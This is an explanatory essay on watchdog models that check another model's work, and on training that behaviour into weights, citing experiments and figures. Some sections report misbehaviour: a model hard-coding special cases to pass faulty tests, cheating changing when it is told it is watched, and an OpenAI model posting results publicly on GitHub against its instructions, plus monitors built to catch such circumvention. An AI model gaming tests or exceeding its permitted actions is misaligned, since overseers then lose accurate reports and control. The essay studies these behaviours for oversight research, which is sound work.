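# Watchdog language models, and what it shows when the behaviour they produce is trained into a model's weights

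## The argument and the terms it uses

A watchdog model is a second language model that checks the work of a first one and can block it, comment on it or ask for another attempt. The pair can behave quite differently from the first model alone, even though neither model's weights have changed. Developers can then train the first model on records of the pair's work, after which it behaves that way without the watchdog. People who work on language models disagree about what this shows about the first model before this training.

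Suppose a software company gives a model the long programming task of adding a payment page to a website. The model writes the code over several hundred steps and reports that it has finished, but it has never run a test. The company then instructs a second copy of the model to ask "has this been tested?" whenever the first copy reports a result. Now the first copy writes tests, runs them, finds a fault in how the page handles refunds and repairs it. The company keeps the transcripts of a few thousand such sessions, removes the question from them and trains the model on what remains. The trained model tests its code before it reports anything, even without a second copy to ask.

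The earlier version could, in one sense, test its code, since it wrote the tests as soon as the question came. But it did not test the code on its own, and a customer who relied on it would have had a broken refund system.

### Weights, prompts, scaffolds and training

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that are set by training rather than by hand and stay fixed while people use the model. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, notes that most of a model's reasoning takes place in huge arrays of numbers that people do not yet know how to interpret. An engineer therefore cannot open the model and find the part that tests code, which is one reason the dispute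 centres on behaviour.

The prompt is the text the model works from when it writes, including its instructions, the user's request and the record of its own work so far. Changing the prompt changes the model's output probabilities but not its weights. A cue is anything in the prompt that calls for the behaviour in question. For example, "Has this been tested?" is a cue for testing.

A scaffold consists of the prompts, code and additional model calls that developers place around a model without changing its weights. AISafety.info calls the term fuzzy but says it typically excludes code that alters the model's internals. Scaffolds let models use tools, search for information and make fewer errors. A watchdog is one kind of scaffold. In the company's case, the main model is the copy that writes the payment page, and the watchdog model is the copy that generates questions about tests.

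Training, by contrast, changes the weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and post-training then makes it usable. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, the machine-learning researcher Raffel describes one camp of developers who think a model's fundamental capabilities come mainly from pre-training, and another, the post-training camp, who work on getting a raw model to answer queries, use tools and carry out tasks, often through demonstrations, human preferences and rewards. A reader who sides with the pre-training camp will tend to see later training as bringing out what is already in the model, and that expectation influences much of the argument about watchdogs.

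Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more selective set of examples. For each example, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives that text a higher probability. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead. The model makes attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of a teacher. The teacher may be a larger model or a whole scaffolded system. In the company's case, the teacher is the main model together with its watchdog, and the student is the main model alone. The starting model is the main model before this distillation, including any earlier fine-tuning.

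Capacity, finally, means what a model can do, as distinct from what it does unasked. Elicitation brings out a capacity the model already has, and teaching gives it one it lacked. Ordinary usage often blurs the two. AISafety.info says that scaffolds "augment" a model's capabilities, which suggests an addition, but also that testers have trouble teasing out a model's "latent capabilities" with prompts alone, which suggests the capabilities were already there. For most purposes this ambiguity does no harm, but the dispute here is entirely about whether a capacity was elicited or taught.

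### The argument from the watchdog

The argument explains why a model that can perform certain reasoning steps doesn't always perform them when the situation calls for them. When asked, a current model will list the constraints on a problem, and it will usually check a new hypothesis against the evidence so far. It can also string two or three such steps together. But on a long task, it often leaves them out if nobody asks for them.

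A common reply is that the model has a metacognitive gap. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that one has been guessing and ought to check. A model with this gap can do X when a prompt tells it to, but fails to do X when only the situation calls for it. The term describes a pattern in behaviour here, and the argument needs no view about what goes on in the model's mind, if it has one. Long tasks make the problem worse, because after several hundred steps the moment for a test looks much like any other moment in the record, and models generally handle very long records less well.

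*Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, also refers to a metacognitive gap. It cites a study as strong evidence that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do less metacognition than people and do it less well, which makes their working long and inefficient. The post predicts that training, scaffolding and prompting will narrow or close the gap in the near future.

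One explanation for the gap is that pre-training doesn't match what people later ask models to do. Pre-training text contains a lot of advice on how to think carefully. A model trained to predict this text learns to write the advice, but only partly learns to follow it. Much of the advice also addresses human mistakes, which often differ from those of language models. For example, a textbook on software testing doesn't need to warn people that they may forget about the textbook two hundred steps later, but a language model may need that warning.

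On this account, the missing part is small, and the watchdog is supposed to be proof of this. The argument is as follows, where X stands for any behaviour of this kind.

1. Alone on a long task, the main model does not do X.
2. When a watchdog model gives it a cue, the same main model does X, and does it competently.
3. The watchdog changed no weights and did none of X itself. So the main model had the capacity to do X.
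4. Developers can distil the pair's behaviour into the main model, which then does X with no cue.
5. So the starting model had the capacity to do X without a cue all along, and merely did not use it by default.

This list contains two separate inferences. The pair inference is that the main model has a capacity because it and the watchdog succeed together. The distillation inference is that the model had the capacity before training because the training succeeded. People tend to confuse the two because both involve the same behaviour, produced by the same model. They need different support, and the support for the pair inference is much stronger.

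### From the pair to the main model

The pair inference is weaker the more the watchdog contributes. In the company's case, the watchdog contributed four words and no code. The main model wrote every test, so its weights were sufficient for writing tests once the cue was in the prompt. If the watchdog had written the tests or pointed to the faulty line in the refund code, the same success would be much weaker evidence about the main model.

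A result produced with a heavier scaffold is harder to credit to the model alone. AISafety.info gives the example of FunSearch, a specialised scaffold around a language model that exploits the structure of a narrow area. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, a well-known question in combinatorics. This does not show that the model could have solved the problem without the scaffold. The discovery belongs to both, and the article says that it depended critically on the model's capabilities.

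Even a four-word question gives the main model information. Somebody at the company knew that programmers should not ship untested code, chose this question from many possible ones, and arranged for it to arrive just when the main model reported a result. The main model therefore showed that it could test when prompted, but not that it could tell when a test was due, because the company had settled that in advance.

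A defender of the argument can answer that the watchdog was a copy of the same model. If the company had given the copy a looser instruction, to read the record and speak up if an important check was missing, and the copy had picked out the missing test, then the judgement about timing would also have come from the same weights. This would make the pair inference considerably stronger. But judging a record when told to look for omissions is still different from noticing an omission in the middle of other work. Someone can catch errors when proofreading a colleague's report and still miss a typing error in the title of their own.

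### From training to what was there before

Successful distillation does not by itself show that the student model already had the capacity. Training can teach a capacity as well as bring out an existing one, and the student would behave the same way in either case.

Training a model to do something doesn't prove that it had the capacity to do it beforehand. Every language model begins as a network of random weights that produces gibberish, and training turns it into a system that writes English. If successful training proved prior capacity, the random network could already write English, and so could every other random network of the same design. The random network had only the capacity to learn to write English, which is much weaker than the capacity to write it.

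A careful version of the argument concludes only that the starting model can learn to do X and does not do X by default. That is hard to dispute, but it does not distinguish the starting model from one that lacks X altogether and learns well. The step from "could learn to test unasked" to "could test unasked" needs a further premise.

Elementary probability makes the same point. Let S be the success of the distillation, P the hypothesis that the capacity was present before it, and A the hypothesis that it was absent. Then

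odds of P against A after S = odds before S × (probability of S if P) ÷ (probability of S if A).

Suppose, with invented figures, that distillation would succeed in 95 per cent of cases where the model had the capacity and in 90 per cent of cases where it did not, because modern training is good at teaching simple habits. Someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that a model had the capacity should then raise that to only about 51 per cent after seeing distillation succeed. Success is strong evidence only if distillation would probably have failed without the capacity, and anyone who draws the inference has to show that.

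In the company's case, the student learned from tests that the starting model had written, so the transcripts contained no testing that the starting model could not produce. Training on them could still teach the starting model something, because the company cut out the watchdog's question. In the original sessions the tests followed that question, but in the edited transcripts they follow the finished code. The edited transcripts therefore link finished code to testing, a link the starting model did not make when left alone. The parties disagree largely about whether this link counts as a new capacity or a small adjustment to an old one.

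The missing connection may be very small. A few dozen bits might be enough to describe it, and 32 bits can pick out one item from about four billion. Those who think the model already contains all the raw materials take this as support. Others reply that the connection is still missing, however short its description, and that somebody has to put it into the weights before the model acts on it. It is also not trivial to find, for every useful prompt and scaffold, training that makes a model behave well beyond the sessions it has seen. A failed distillation would prove little, since the transcripts or the method might be at fault.

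Another doubt is how far the argument extends beyond its example. Testing code and listing constraints are visible steps with names. A critic can say that such steps are products of thinking, and that much of the process behind them never appears in what people write down or in what a model prints. A model that takes every step on the list may then still lack much that nobody has listed. This objection does not affect the case of the untested payment page, but it weakens any claim, based on a handful of such cases, that a model has all the ingredients of good judgement and needs only a reminder.

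The gap has also lasted. Reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks, and a model that checks its work finishes more of them, so if the pieces were already there, one might expect this training to have joined them by now. Some who find the argument attractive are puzzled by this and unsure whether their picture of the model is wrong or whether joining the pieces takes more work than they had supposed.

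Someone who only wants to know whether future models will test their code doesn't need to know which explanation is right, since the gap closes in both. The answer matters more to people who evaluate models for dangerous abilities. AISafety.info argues that evaluators should push a model to its limits, because users will inevitably build scaffolds around it once it is released. If a watchdog and a short course of training only bring out what a model can already do, an evaluator who examined the starting model alone has underrated it. If they teach it something new, the evaluator described the starting model correctly, and the danger lies in what somebody adds later.

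The parties disagree about how much the training had to add and whether knowing when to act is part of the capacity. Some hold that the starting model already had the capacity, and that the watchdog and the distillation only brought it out. Others say that the watchdog or the training supplied something the starting model lacked, even if it was only the knowledge of when to act. A third group holds instead that a model can have a capacity to different degrees, depending on how much prompting, sampling or training it takes to get the behaviour.

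## How a watchdog changes what a fixed model does

A watchdog acts on the main model through a loop run by ordinary code. The main model makes an attempt, such as a finished payment page. The code sends the watchdog the task, the attempt and instructions on what to look for. The watchdog writes a verdict, which may be a bare pass or fail, a detailed critique or a call to stop. Depending on the verdict, the code delivers the work, runs the main model again or hands the session to a person. The loop needs a limit on the number of rounds, since a strict watchdog could otherwise keep rejecting a weak main model's work forever.

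The main model's weights stay the same, so the behaviour can change only if different attempts are let through or the main model reads something different. Selection means that the watchdog blocks bad attempts and the code draws new ones from the main model. Added text means that the watchdog's critique goes into the main model's prompt. Notice means that the developers tell the main model that something or someone is watching, which can change its work before any check happens. The software company's watchdog used added text, because its question about tests went into the prompt. Many systems combine these routes, which makes it harder to tell how much of a good result came from the main model.

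### Selection

Suppose the watchdog can only pass or block an attempt. After a block, the code throws the attempt away and runs the main model again on the same prompt. The main model is still exactly as likely to write any particular answer, but the user sees only answers that the watchdog passed.

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the main model writes output y when given prompt x, and let a(y) be the chance that the watchdog passes y. The accepted outputs then follow

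q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · a(y).

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible outputs, which is the share of attempts that the watchdog passes, gives probabilities. The formula assumes that the program picks words with some randomness, because a program that always picks the most likely word would write the blocked answer again.

If a main model is right 60 per cent of the time, 600 of its 1,000 answers are right and 400 are wrong. A watchdog that passes 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones accepts 570 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones, so 570 of the 650 accepted answers, or 87.7 per cent, are right. If the watchdog tends to miss the same errors as the main model and passes 80 per cent of wrong answers, it accepts 320 of them, and only 64 per cent of accepted answers are right.

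| Main model right | Watchdog passes right answers | Watchdog passes wrong answers | Accepted answers right | Average attempts per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 20% | 87.7% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 95% | 80% | 64.0% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 20% | 0.47% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | about 1,050 |

A watchdog multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor, the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. That factor is 4.75 for the better watchdog and about 1.2 for the one with shared blind spots. The better watchdog helps a lot if the model is right more often than not, but very little if the model is right once in 1,000 tries, because the watchdog still passes about 210 wrong answers for every right one.

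Selection can't produce an answer that the main model never writes, because zero multiplied by any pass rate is still zero. Success through selection is therefore good evidence for the pair inference (the step from the pair's success to the main model's capacity), since the main model wrote every accepted answer by itself, from the original prompt. But as the last row of the table shows, a flawless watchdog could make a model look perfect even if the model needs about a thousand attempts to get one answer right. Most people would hesitate to say that such a model can do the task.

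### Critique in the prompt

When the code adds a critique to the prompt, the main model draws its next attempt from p(y | x, y₀, c), where y₀ is its earlier attempt and c is the critique. This distribution differs from p(y | x) and can give a high probability to an answer that the main model would almost never write otherwise. The critique may be a four-word reminder or the full solution, and the pair inference is much weaker when it is the full solution.

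In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) tested a detailed form of critique called verbal process supervision. The main model writes out its reasoning in steps. The watchdog, usually a stronger model, labels each step correct, partly correct or incorrect, describes the problem and gives a correction for incorrect steps. The main model then writes a new attempt, keeping the steps that passed. The loop ends when the watchdog finds no errors or after a maximum number of rounds, which Chen varied from one to four.

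The tests were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (a programming benchmark). The table lists the eleven set-ups for which Chen reports the main model's score without help. Each pair's score is its best across the four limits.

| Test | Watchdog / main model | Main model alone | Watchdog alone | Best score as a pair |
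|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, high effort / low effort | 92.8% | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| GPQA | GLM-5.1 / Nemotron-3-Super | 79.2% | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| GPQA | Gemma 4 31B / GPT-OSS 20B | 71.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS 120B / GPT-OSS 20B | 71.5% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| AIME | GPT-5.4 Nano, high effort / low effort | 26.7% | 26.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME | GLM-5.1 / Nemotron-3-Super | 90.2% | 92.7% | 80.0% |
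| AIME | Gemma 4 31B / GPT-OSS 20B | 11.7% | 89.2% | 70.0% |
| AIME | GPT-OSS 120B / GPT-OSS 20B | 11.7% | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | GLM-5.1 / Nemotron-3-Super | 78.9% | 77.8% | 15.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemma 4 31B / GPT-OSS 20B | 70.0% | 80.0% | 36.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS 120B / GPT-OSS 20B | 70.0% | 60.0% | 41.2% |

The scores show that critique helped in six of these set-ups and hurt in five, although Chen's summary counts five gains and six losses. Three of the gains are very large, all on the mathematics problems, and the other three are smaller than three points, all on the science questions. Choosing the best of four limits after seeing the scores somewhat inflates the pair's results. Each figure also comes from a single run, and Chen warns that the 2.1-point gain for GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

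Even the large gains are weak evidence about the main model. GPT-OSS 20B rose from 11.7 to 70.0 per cent on the mathematics problems with a watchdog that scored 89.2 per cent on its own. A watchdog that can solve the problem can also put much of the solution into its critique. In one of Chen's examples, the main model has the right strategy but counts zero in both the even and the odd cases. The watchdog approves the first four steps, points out the double count in the fifth and tells the main model to subtract one.

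GPT-5.4 Nano's score rose from 26.7 to 90.0 per cent with a watchdog, but much of this gain may come from a difference in test conditions. The gain would otherwise be better evidence, because the watchdog was the same model with a higher setting for reasoning effort. Chen also drew five answers from the main model without a watchdog and took the most common one, which scored 88.9 per cent. That result is hard to reconcile with the score of 26.7. If a model is right 26.7 per cent of the time, five draws will contain a right answer on at most 79 per cent of questions on average, since 1 − 0.733⁵ ≈ 0.79, and a vote among the draws can't be expected to do better. The low score therefore probably comes from different test conditions, such as a tighter limit on length.

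Chen argues that the detail of the critique matters most. When the same watchdog could comment only on the final answer, the GPT-5.4 pair scored 86.4 per cent on the science questions, while the main model alone scored 92.8 per cent. Step-by-step critique also lowered the score, to 87.9 per cent, with a limit of one round, but raised it to 94.9 per cent with a limit of four. More rounds did not reliably help other pairs. Chen suggests this is because watchdogs sometimes criticise correct steps and because repeated rewriting adds new errors.

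The programming results are the worst, with a fall from 78.9 to 15.4 per cent. Chen argues that many faults in code appear only when the code runs, so a watchdog that only reads the code cannot detect them. This would explain why critique failed to help, but not why the score fell, because a watchdog that detected no faults would leave correct programs alone. Either the critiques led the main model to break working programs, or the pair and the main model were tested under different conditions.

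Chen also reports a correlation of 0.90 between the gain and the watchdog's lead over the main model when each works alone. The correlation calculated from all eleven set-ups in the table is about 0.64. A stronger watchdog does seem to help, but the gain tracks its lead much less closely than Chen reports.

Researchers already had doubts about critique without outside help. In 2023 Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which Chen cites for the limits of self-correction without external feedback and for the harm that reflection can do to an already competent model. But in 2024 Liu and colleagues published *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. Chen later tested the same question with pairs of one model at two effort settings. The results do not overturn the older doubt, because one gain is within the range of chance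 and a simple vote nearly matches the other.

### Guidance while the model writes

A watchdog can intervene before an attempt is finished. In *MENTORCOLLAB*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a large model mentor a small one as the small one wrote. At a random quarter of positions in the text, the code compares the next word each model would write. If the words differ, each model writes a 16-token continuation (a token is a word or part of a word), and a verifier chooses which to keep. In one version, the verifier is the small model itself, which picks between options A and B without being told which model wrote which. In the other, it is a small separate network that the researchers trained for the purpose. The small model's weights stay fixed in both versions.

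Wang and colleagues tested five small models, each with three mentors, on mathematics, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Averaged over the mentors, the small models improved in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, and the average gain was 3.0 percentage points. On average, the mentors contributed 18.4 per cent of the tokens in the final text.

The code cut every answer off at 512 tokens, and the mentors often did very badly alone under this limit. One mentor, Qwen3-14B, scored 1.8 per cent on the mathematics problems because it rarely finished its long reasoning. Its short contributions still helped the small models. A pair can also beat both of its models when they score about the same alone. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the small Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.4 per cent alone and its mentor 45.0 per cent, while together they scored 51.2 per cent.

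Guidance could also hurt performance. Llama 3.2 3B scored 53.1 per cent alone on commonsense reasoning, and every mentor lowered its score with either verifier. When Wang and colleagues removed the verifier and inserted the mentor's text directly, the strongest small model did much worse if the mentor intervened often. Some weaker models did better without the verifier, because it had rejected useful advice. The pair's success therefore depended on judging when to take advice. In one version the small model made that judgement itself, but only after the code prompted it to choose.

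*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) examines bad advice more closely, starting with an existing method called Nudging, in which a small, tuned model guides a larger, untuned one. Whenever the larger model's most likely next word has a probability below 40 per cent, the code uses the small model's next word instead. Across nine models and six benchmarks, this helped some pairs of models and badly damaged the performance of others. On three of the benchmarks, pairs with more interventions did significantly worse.

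Gan and colleagues tested whether too much intervention causes bad results by stopping all guidance once it had supplied 15 per cent of the words. All four pairs they tried did worse than before. Frequent intervention is better understood as a symptom of poor advice. Such advice leads the main model into text that is hard for it to continue, its confidence drops again, and the low confidence triggers more advice.

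Their remedy is to mix the two models' probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting a word outright:

P(w) = α · P_guide(w) + (1 − α) · P_main(w).

Here w is a possible next word, and the weight α rises with the guide's confidence relative to the main model's. Because mixing adds the two sets of probabilities, the guide can supply a word to which the main model assigns zero probability. Selection cannot do this, because it multiplies the main model's probabilities. The weight depends on the guide's confidence, not its accuracy, so a guide that is confidently wrong still gets a large weight.

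The evidence that mixing helps is weak, and weaker than the evidence that guidance often fails. The largest improvement that Gan and colleagues report is 50 per cent, a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers in a sample of 100 safety prompts. On the full set, the same pair scored 90 per cent with or without mixing. Across all the full test sets, mixing added at most two percentage points.

### Telling the model that someone is watching

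Telling the main model that it is being watched can change what it does even when nobody is watching, because the model sees only the sentence in the prompt. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran a controlled comparison with Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, using 60 programming tasks. Each task included one test that required a wrong answer, so a program could pass every test only by cheating. With ordinary instructions, the model cheated on 22 of the 60 tasks, each time by writing a special case into its program to pass the faulty test.

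Ghosh then added one sentence to the instructions and ran the same tasks again. When told that an AI reviewer would read the session record and look for cheating, the model cheated on 8 tasks. It cheated on 6 when told the reviewer would be human, and on 6 when told only "This session is recorded." The model received no critiques while it worked and nobody blocked its attempts, so neither of those routes can explain the drop. On 30 tasks with sound tests, the model did about as well as before, though 30 tasks are too few to reliably show a small loss.

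The sentence that worked best, "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", mentioned no observer. With it, the model cheated on only one task. A notice about watching may therefore work partly by reminding the model of a rule. This explanation fits the AI-review notice, which mentioned cheating, better than the bare statement about recording, which named no rule. Ghosh concludes that his data cannot separate the effect of such a reminder from the effect of being watched.

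In a later run, Ghosh told the model that the session was recorded but also gave it an extra tool, which he falsely described as unrecorded. If fear of detection had been holding the cheating down, the model should have cheated more when given the tool. It cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, against 6 with the recording notice alone and 24 with no notice. The run was large enough to rule out a full return to the rate without a notice, but it could easily have missed a rise halfway back to it.

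A notice in the instructions also reaches the model before it starts writing code, whereas a watchdog that checks finished work can only catch a cheat afterwards. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed, the model wrote the special case into its first version of the program, before running any tests.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports a weaker effect in a larger experiment. The researchers put 1,260 copies of seven models into teams of three, gave them similar tasks with one faulty test, and told half the teams that a human auditor read the team chat. Cheating was three to eight percentage points lower in those teams, depending on what a scripted teammate had posted. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, and the notice was about the chat rather than the code. An earlier study by the same group also found only weak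 effects from a note about an auditor.

The notice raised the share of models that discussed their tasks in the chat from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Ozer and colleagues had told the models not to do this and expected an auditor to discourage it. Most of the posts about tasks pointed out the faulty test, and 12 addressed "the team lead". The mention of an auditor may have made the chat look like a way to reach a person in charge.

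Both experiments included Claude Sonnet 5.5. It cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's tasks but never in the team experiment, with or without an auditor. A notice can only reduce cheating that the tasks and instructions would otherwise produce, so the size of Ghosh's effect may not carry over to other work.

Telling a model who is observing can also change its writing style. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2 under five descriptions of who was observing. They measured vocabulary as the number of different words divided by the total. Over a debate, this ratio rose by about 24 to 25 per cent under human monitoring, 22 per cent under an automated auditor and 18 per cent before a passive audience. Part of the difference may come from length, because messages were longer before the passive audience and longer texts tend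 to repeat more words. The experiment gives no reason to expect more careful work.

### Blind spots that two models share

In the example of selection, accuracy fell from 87.7 to 64 per cent when the watchdog passed 80 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 20. If the watchdog is a copy of the main model, it has the same training and the same standard for good work, so it may approve exactly what the main model got wrong. The blogger henryaj makes this point in *You've got it* about a mode of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in which a second model checks the first one's commands for safety. He compares it with the system that pulls a fighter jet out of a dive when the pilot has blacked out, which is useful because it works differently from a pilot and watches for one specific danger.

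The post is an argument without data. Gan and colleagues come closer to providing evidence. They suggest that the guide often struggles at the same points in a text as the model it guides, but they infer this from the poor results of pairs with many interventions and do not measure how often the two models make the same mistake. Their guides were also much smaller than the main models, so some of the bad advice could be due to the guides being less capable.

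Ghosh's results suggest the opposite. He used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge finished sessions, most of them by Sonnet itself. The judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, though all five contained real departures, such as attempts to install software. In terms of the selection formula, it passed no wrong answers and nearly all the right ones.

The difference may come from the kind of error. Any model that looks for a special case written for one test can easily recognise it. The models that cheated could recognise it too. When Ghosh asked for a final report, all 55 named the special case, although Sonnet and Opus, a larger Anthropic model, had never mentioned one unasked. A false belief about how refunds work is harder to catch, because a second copy that shares the belief will read the faulty code and find that it does what the refund rules require. A copy is therefore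 likely to be a better watchdog against shortcuts and forgotten steps, such as the untested payment page, than against mistaken beliefs.

### A watchdog in use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a watchdog outside the laboratory test. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model kept trying when it met an obstacle, and at times it went beyond what its users had allowed. In one case it was told to post results only to an internal Slack channel, but it also published them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model.

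OpenAI's existing controls had judged actions one at a time, but in a long session, steps that each look acceptable can add up to something no user would approve. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether to continue. This is closest to selection, except that a person makes the final choice. OpenAI then restored limited access, and in July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

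To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before and that those they missed were of low severity, but it gives no figures for either claim. It also acknowledges that the first version interrupted users too often, so the safeguards blocked some acceptable work too.

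OpenAI had also retrained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, after finding that its models were worse at this. OpenAI says the retraining kept the model within its limits for longer. OpenAI also gave users better views of long sessions. The better behaviour after access returned could therefore come from the monitor, the new weights or more attentive users. To separate the first two, OpenAI would have to run the old model with the monitor and the retrained model without it on the same tasks, and it has published neither comparison.

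## How behaviour under a watchdog is trained into the weights

A watchdog uses extra computation every time it runs, and its effect ends when the developers switch it off. To make the behaviour last, they can turn the two models' joint work into training data for the main model. Most ways of doing this are forms of context distillation, in which the teacher is a model with extra text in its prompt and the student is trained to do as well without that text. The extra text can be a watchdog's critique or a four-word question about tests.

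*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) credits the technique to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022). In the older form, the teacher writes answers with the extra text in its prompt, and the student trains on those answers without that text. The software company trained its main model in much the same way.

In the newer form, called on-policy, the student does the writing:

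1. The student gets the task without the extra text and writes a complete answer.
2. A copy of the model gets the task, the extra text and the student's answer. It writes nothing itself. The program only reads off the probability that the copy gives to each possible next token at every point in the answer.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the student's own and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer together.

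The student then writes new answers with its changed weights, and the cycle repeats.

### The loss

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give a loss that covers both forms:

L(θ) = E over s ∼ d_μ of [ w(s) · D_f( q(·|sᵀ) ‖ π_θ(·|s) ) ].

- θ stands for the student's weights.
- s is a state, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far.
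- μ is whichever model writes the text, and d_μ is the distribution of states that its writing produces. E is the average over those states.
- w(s) is a weight of zero or more, which lets developers make some states count for more than others.
- π_θ(·|s) is the student's set of probabilities for the next token in state s.
- sᵀ is the teacher's view of the same state, which may include text that the student doesn't see, and q(·|sᵀ) is the teacher's set of probabilities.
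- D_f measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they match.

In context distillation, sᵀ is s with the extra text added. The model that writes the training text, μ, is the teacher in the older form and the current student in the on-policy form.

D_f is usually one of two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Forward KL sums q · log(q/π) over all possible tokens, and reverse KL sums π · log(π/q). Suppose the student has just finished the payment page and can either run a test or report that the work is done. With the company's question in its prompt, the teacher gives testing a 90 per cent probability. The two losses, calculated with natural logarithms, are as follows.

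| Student's probability of testing | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.29 | 5.89 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

Both losses fall to zero as the student's rate of testing approaches the teacher's. They differ most for a student that almost never tests. Forward KL keeps growing as the student's probability of testing shrinks, but reverse KL can't go above 2.30 in this example. Reverse KL is therefore almost the same for a student that tests once in 1,000 times as for one that never does, and at the start of training it does little to make a student that rarely tests do so more often.

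The student writes its own answers during training because its mistakes lead to situations that the teacher's answers never reach. If the student takes a wrong step in a proof, a perfect proof by the teacher doesn't show how to continue from there. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning that if a learner makes errors at a small rate ε in the situations its teacher visited, its worst-case loss over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². Doubling the length of a session can therefore quadruple the loss, which matters for tasks of several hundred steps. Training on the situations the learner itself reaches helps, but only if the teacher knows how to recover from the learner's mistakes. A teacher that is a copy of the student may not, since it can share the mistaken belief that led to the error.

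### Results from distilling a prompt

Ye and colleagues tested on-policy context distillation with two kinds of extra text. For mathematics problems and two puzzle games, the text was a list of lessons a model had drawn from its own earlier attempts. For medical questions and detecting harmful content, it was a set of instructions that other researchers had optimised for the task. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student as it was before training, with the text in its prompt. Training took 50 steps of 128 examples each. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of correct answers or games won.

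| Model and task | Starting model | With the text in its prompt | Older form of distillation | On-policy form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

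Both forms of distillation work, and the gap between them is often small. Each game was tested on 128 positions, and the on-policy form led on Sokoban by three of them. Its lead of 5.3 points on the medical questions is more convincing, because that test had 500 questions.

In every row, the trained student also beats the model that had the text in its prompt. On the safety task, the instructions alone raised Llama from 30.7 to 69.5 per cent, and training raised it by about another 14 points. Part of the reason may be that the student was trained on thousands of examples from the same collection as the test. A distilled model's score overstates what the starting model could do with only the text in its prompt. The column for the prompted model gives that result.

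### Training on a critic's corrections

Developers can distil a watchdog loop into the main model by training it either to produce the corrected work without a checking step or to do the checking itself. Most of the research concerns the first approach.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, used a frozen critic to help train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems. The small model writes a solution in numbered steps. The critic, a 32-billion-parameter model called QwQ-32B, receives this solution and a correct one from the dataset. It copies the small model's correct steps word for word and rewrites the faulty ones, keeping as close as it can to the small model's approach. The teacher is the starting version of the small model with this critique in its prompt, and it scores the small model's solution token by token.

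Kara and Ersoy compared this with two alternatives. In one, the teacher saw the reference solution instead of a critique. In the other, there was no teacher and the model learned by GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO draws several solutions to the same problem and scores each one 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution then gets a value called its advantage,

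A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is its score, r̄ is the average score in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If two solutions out of eight are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. A solution with nine good steps and one bad one therefore loses probability on all ten.

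GRPO also provides no training signal when a group's solutions are all right or all wrong, because every score then equals the group's average. This was true of 63 to 68 per cent of groups in the experiments in *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

Kara and Ersoy tested each method on 30 problems, with 12 answers to each.

| Training method | All answers correct | Problems right by majority vote | Problems with at least one right answer |
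|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 8 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
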